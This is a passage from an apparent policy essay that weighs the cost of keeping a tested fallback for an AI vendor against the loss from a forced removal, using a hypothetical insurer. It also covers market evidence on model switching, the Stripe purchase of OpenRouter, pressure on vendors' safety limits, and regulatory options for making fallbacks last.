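A simple rule compares the yearly cost of preparation with the loss it avoids. Let *p* be the chance in any year of a forced removal, meaning that the insurer loses the incumbent system at a time it didn't choose. Without preparation, the expected yearly loss is *p* × unprepared loss. With preparation, it is the yearly premium *c* plus *p* × prepared loss. Preparation is cheaper if:

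*p* > *c* ÷ (unprepared loss − prepared loss)

Suppose a forced removal would cost the insurer $0.5 million if it was prepared and $3 million if it wasn't, mostly for temporary staff, a rushed contract and compensation for late payments. Being prepared would then save $2.5 million, so a premium of $200,000 a year for staying replaceable breaks even if the chance of a forced removal is 8% a year ($200,000 ÷ $2.5 million). The insurer should pay the premium if it expects a forced removal more often than about once every 12 or 13 years.

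| Change to the example | Break-even chance a year |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Premium falls to $100,000 | 4% |
| Premium rises to $400,000 | 16% |
| Unprepared loss rises to $6 million | 3.6% |
| Unprepared loss falls to $1.5 million | 20% |
| Prepared loss rises to $1.5 million | 13% |
| The fallback has a 30% chance of failing when needed | 11% |

The last row assumes that a failed fallback leaves the insurer as badly off as if it had never prepared, which raises the expected prepared loss to $1.25 million. The same calculation applies if one government order removes both vendors' models. If a drill finds the fault and the insurer repairs it, the threshold moves back towards 8%.

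The insurer can estimate its premium and its losses fairly well, but it has little evidence for estimating the chance of removal. Routine retirements happen about once a year, but this calculation excludes them because they come with notice and a successor. It includes the removals of Claude at the Pentagon and of Fable 5, but two cases aren't enough to estimate a yearly rate for an ordinary insurer.

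Preparation may also save money in years without a removal. In the insurer's renewal decision, a proven fallback lowered the most that the vendor could overcharge by $240,000 a year. If the vendor would otherwise have charged the maximum, preparation is worthwhile even with no chance of removal. If the fallback saves only $100,000 a year in negotiations, the net premium is $100,000, and preparation is worthwhile once the annual chance of removal exceeds 4%.

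#### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only the insurer's losses, but a forced removal would also harm claimants. Suppose delays and wrong decisions would cost them $2 million if the insurer was unprepared and $0.5 million if it was prepared. Including these losses raises the avoided loss to $4 million and lowers the threshold to 5%. If the true chance of a forced removal is 6%, preparation benefits the insurer and claimants combined, but the insurer saves money by skipping it.

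The rule also treats each year separately, but dependence accumulates, so an insurer that follows it can end up in a position it would have paid to avoid. Suppose the chance of removal is 5% every year. This is below the 8% threshold, so the insurer doesn't pay for preparation. Five years later it has built more around the assistant, and an unprepared removal would cost $6 million. Engineers who knew the old connections have left, so preparation now costs $500,000 a year and would still leave a loss of $1 million. The threshold has risen to 10%, and the insurer again doesn't pay. If it had prepared from the start and kept its original costs, the threshold would now be 3.6% and paying would be the right choice.

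A fallback without AI is far more expensive. At 35 minutes a claim, the insurer would need about 45 handlers to process 10,000 claims a month, 33 more than it has. If each costs $70,000 a year, keeping the extra 33 would cost $2.3 million a year, more than the assistant costs. Even if they reduced the loss from a removal by the same $2.5 million, the chance of a removal would have to be 92% a year for the insurer to break even. No firm would pay that for commercial reasons, but this is the fallback that matters most for gradual disempowerment.

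### Reasons to expect competition to erode replaceability

Suppose two insurers compete and only one pays the $200,000. The other can charge $1.67 less per claim and adopt new features as soon as they appear. The saving is immediate, while the benefit of preparation comes rarely and goes partly to claimants. The managers who cancelled the drills may have changed jobs before anyone needs the fallback. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to weaken human oversight.

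Economic theory gives this argument some support. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) models firms that buy from one another and choose how much to spend on reliable supply. They tend to spend too little, because consumers keep part of the benefit and because a reliable firm also helps the firms that buy from it. The chance to win customers from rivals can encourage firms to spend more, but not enough to close the gap in fragile networks. An insurer that kept paying claims while its competitors waited for a failed vendor would presumably gain some customers, though few people choose an insurer while making a claim.

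*Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) finds that private spending on backups is generally inefficient because of the hold-up problem, in which one firm pays for an investment and its trading partners then bargain for a share of the gain. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms that automate so much that both owners and workers end up worse off, and concludes that no market force can stop them. That paper is about jobs, but the employees who leave could also have done the work without AI. Its model has one sector, one period and identical firms, and neither paper studies AI fallbacks directly.

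Data on customers' behaviour are consistent with the pessimistic view. Demirer and colleagues found that, in any given month, more than half of the firms using AI models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, used only one. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation with alternatives. The less-used models could still be tested standbys, since a standby needs little traffic. The data also exclude any fallback that a firm keeps outside Azure, and OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time.

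Surveys suggest more variety. The 81% of enterprises in Messer's chart matches a figure in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z. But the survey counts model families "in testing or production", so the figure includes companies that are merely trying out two alternatives. The survey also reports that switching costs are rising.

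None of this shows that competition causes firms to neglect their fallbacks, which they might also do because they have never needed one. BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, argues that lock-in can result from rational decisions by both the vendor and the customer. A fair test would follow firms in the same industry and check whether those that paid for a fallback grew more slowly than those that didn't.

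### Reasons to expect competition to reward it

The opposing argument is that the ability to switch is useful all the time, because the best and cheapest model keeps changing. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been released by February of that year, according to Demirer and colleagues. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so the drop is equivalent to going from about two equal competitors to nearly five.

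Price differences are also large. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to save several million dollars. If switching cut its bill by even a quarter, the insurer would save $500,000 a year, two and a half times the cost of staying replaceable.

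But most customers don't take such savings. Open-weight models' share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Benchmarks may not measure differences in quality that customers care about, or switching may cost more than it saves. OpenRouter's users chose a service designed for switching, so they probably move between models more readily than an insurer would.

Much of the turnover comes from customers upgrading to a newer model from the same vendor. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes that new models rarely take users from rival companies. Frequent releases therefore give customers more reason to be able to retest quickly than to prepare to leave their vendor.

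#### Cheaper migration with AI

AI can now do much of the coding in a migration. *What a diff makes* (2025) used language models to update existing software, and in one case study the GPT-4o fees were $3.79 with one method and $0.41 with another. Those figures exclude the time people spend checking the result. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so model fees are unlikely to make a migration expensive. Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that customers can therefore negotiate harder with their software suppliers.

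This should reduce the $50,000 the insurer spends on engineers, and perhaps the cost of rewriting prompts. It won't help as much with the rest. The delays in the insurer's drill, for example, had nothing to do with coding speed. Cheaper migration doesn't make people migrate in time either. Most migrations in Kim's data were late, even though AI assistants helped with many of them. An agent supplied by the incumbent vendor may also steer the new code towards that vendor's products, as Catal and colleagues found.

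#### Gateways as a business

Investors now put a high value on software that makes switching easy. The payments company Stripe announced in August 2026 that it would buy OpenRouter, and completed the purchase on 10 November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). The companies didn't disclose the price, but The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more* cites reports of $7.5 billion in the New York Times and more than $8 billion in Axios. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier.

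OpenRouter (2026) says it gives more than 10 million developers and companies access to over 400 models. That is strong evidence that customers want a choice of models, but weaker evidence that they want fallbacks, because they may use a gateway to cut costs or get a single bill. Stripe may also have paid partly for a position in the market. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* notes that Stripe already handled payments for companies that sell AI and now also serves those that buy it.

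The gateway can itself become hard to replace. OpenRouter has promised that its routing will continue to depend only on what is best for the user, whatever its parent company wants. A customer can't easily check that promise, so the insurer should keep a tested way to reach at least one vendor directly.

Gateways also do little for customers that depend on one model's abilities. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) expects gateways to lower switching costs over time. But it argues that a firm can remain tied to one provider even when many compete, for example because it has built its product around one model's features or a fine-tuned version of that model.

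The evidence suggests that competition will lead firms to pay for some kinds of replaceability and not others. Firms have good commercial reasons to buy a gateway, keep test cases and upgrade quickly. They have weaker reasons to maintain a full standby and rehearse losing their vendor, and almost none to pay people who could do the work without AI.

### Does easy replacement weaken safety limits?

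A vendor that forbids harmful uses of its model can lose customers to one that allows them. Suppose the insurer's vendor forbids using its model to write claim denials designed to make claimants give up, and such denials would save the insurer $600,000. If switching vendors costs $900,000, an insurer that cares only about money stays and obeys the rule. If portability and drills reduce the switching cost to $400,000, it leaves. Knowing this, the vendor might drop the rule.

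The Pentagon replaced Anthropic after a dispute over limits of this kind. Gateways could add to the pressure on vendors to loosen them. In *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, Albergotti (2026) considers a possible future in which routers find the cheapest model that meets a customer's requirements for quality, speed and reliability. In such a market, a vendor's safety limits would not help it win business unless customers or the law also required them.

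However, high switching costs are an unreliable way to protect those limits. They keep customers with careless vendors as well as careful ones, so they would stop the insurer from leaving if its vendor weakened its safeguards. They also didn't preserve Anthropic's limits at the Pentagon, which left despite the trouble of switching, and other customers who want a forbidden use badly enough may do the same.

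The objection still holds where the customer wants to remove a limit that no law requires. Making replacement easier then takes away some of a responsible vendor's influence. The best remedy is to apply the most important limits to every vendor, so that customers can't avoid them by switching. A regulator could also require a replacement to pass the same safety tests as the incumbent. The insurer could do this voluntarily by including requests in its test suite that a good model should refuse.

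### Ways to make the practice last

If competing firms won't pay for a full fallback, someone has to require it or share the cost. A rule that applies to all competitors also removes the advantage of skipping the fallback, at least within one country.

| Route | Who pays | How it can decay into paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The regulated firm or vendor, then its customers | Firms file generic exit plans; lawmakers add exemptions |
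| Public purchasing | Taxpayers, through higher bids | Officials grant waivers or accept promises of effort |
| Supervision | Supervised firms, through fees and staff time | Inspectors check that a plan exists, not that it works |
| Insurance against interruption | The policyholder, through its premium | Applicants fill in a questionnaire that nobody verifies |
| Longer retirement notice | The vendor, then all its customers through prices | Vendors move the date; customers start late anyway |

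**Legal duties** reach the most firms, but lawmakers can narrow them later, as the Digital Omnibus would do for some older cloud contracts. They also burden small firms more, because an insurer with a tenth of the claims would still need the same 300 test cases and much of the same engineering. If replaceability added $120,000 to its costs, it would pay $10 a claim instead of $1.67. A sensible duty would therefore vary with how much an interruption could harm other people. A company that uses AI to draft advertisements could manage with a list of alternatives and a few test cases.

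**Public purchasing** doesn't need a general law, and a large buyer can persuade vendors to offer terms that smaller customers may then get too. But it depends on a budget that officials can cut before the fallback is ready, as happened with the second F-35 engine. An agency that wants the protection to last should pay for the standby and the drills in the same contract as the main system, so that nobody can quietly drop them to save money.

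**Supervision** is the option best suited to checking whether a fallback works, because supervisors can return every year and ask for more evidence. But they often accept documents when they could ask for the results of a drill, including the error rates, the backlog and the faults that staff found. A supervisor that reads hundreds of exit plans can also notice dangers that no single firm would, such as too many firms relying on the same standby vendor. The cost of skilled inspectors limits how many firms a supervisor can cover.

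**Insurance** would put a price on the risk. Some policies already compensate a business for income it loses when a supplier fails, and an underwriter could charge less to a customer with a tested fallback. But in the break-even example, with a 5% chance of removal, preparation reduces the expected loss by only $125,000 a year (5% of $2.5 million). An underwriter couldn't afford a larger discount than that, so the discount wouldn't cover the $200,000 cost of preparation. Insurance therefore encourages firms to prepare mainly where preparation already pays for itself. It also leaves out most of the harm to claimants, and one vendor's failure could produce so many claims at once that underwriters limit or exclude the risk.

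**Longer retirement notice** is the cheapest option for customers, because the vendor initially pays to keep old models running on computers it could use for new ones. Judging by Kim's data, it may get more customers to migrate on time, but it doesn't help in a sudden suspension.

For deployments whose failure would harm many people, the strongest combination is probably a legal duty to hold switching drills, with a supervisor who examines the results. The duty imposes the expense on competitors too, and the supervisor makes it harder to comply only on paper. Expiry dates could help if renewal required a recent drill, since renewals easily become automatic otherwise. The supervisor should also choose the day of some drills, because a firm can improve a written plan in the week before an inspection much more easily than it can repair a standby that doesn't work.
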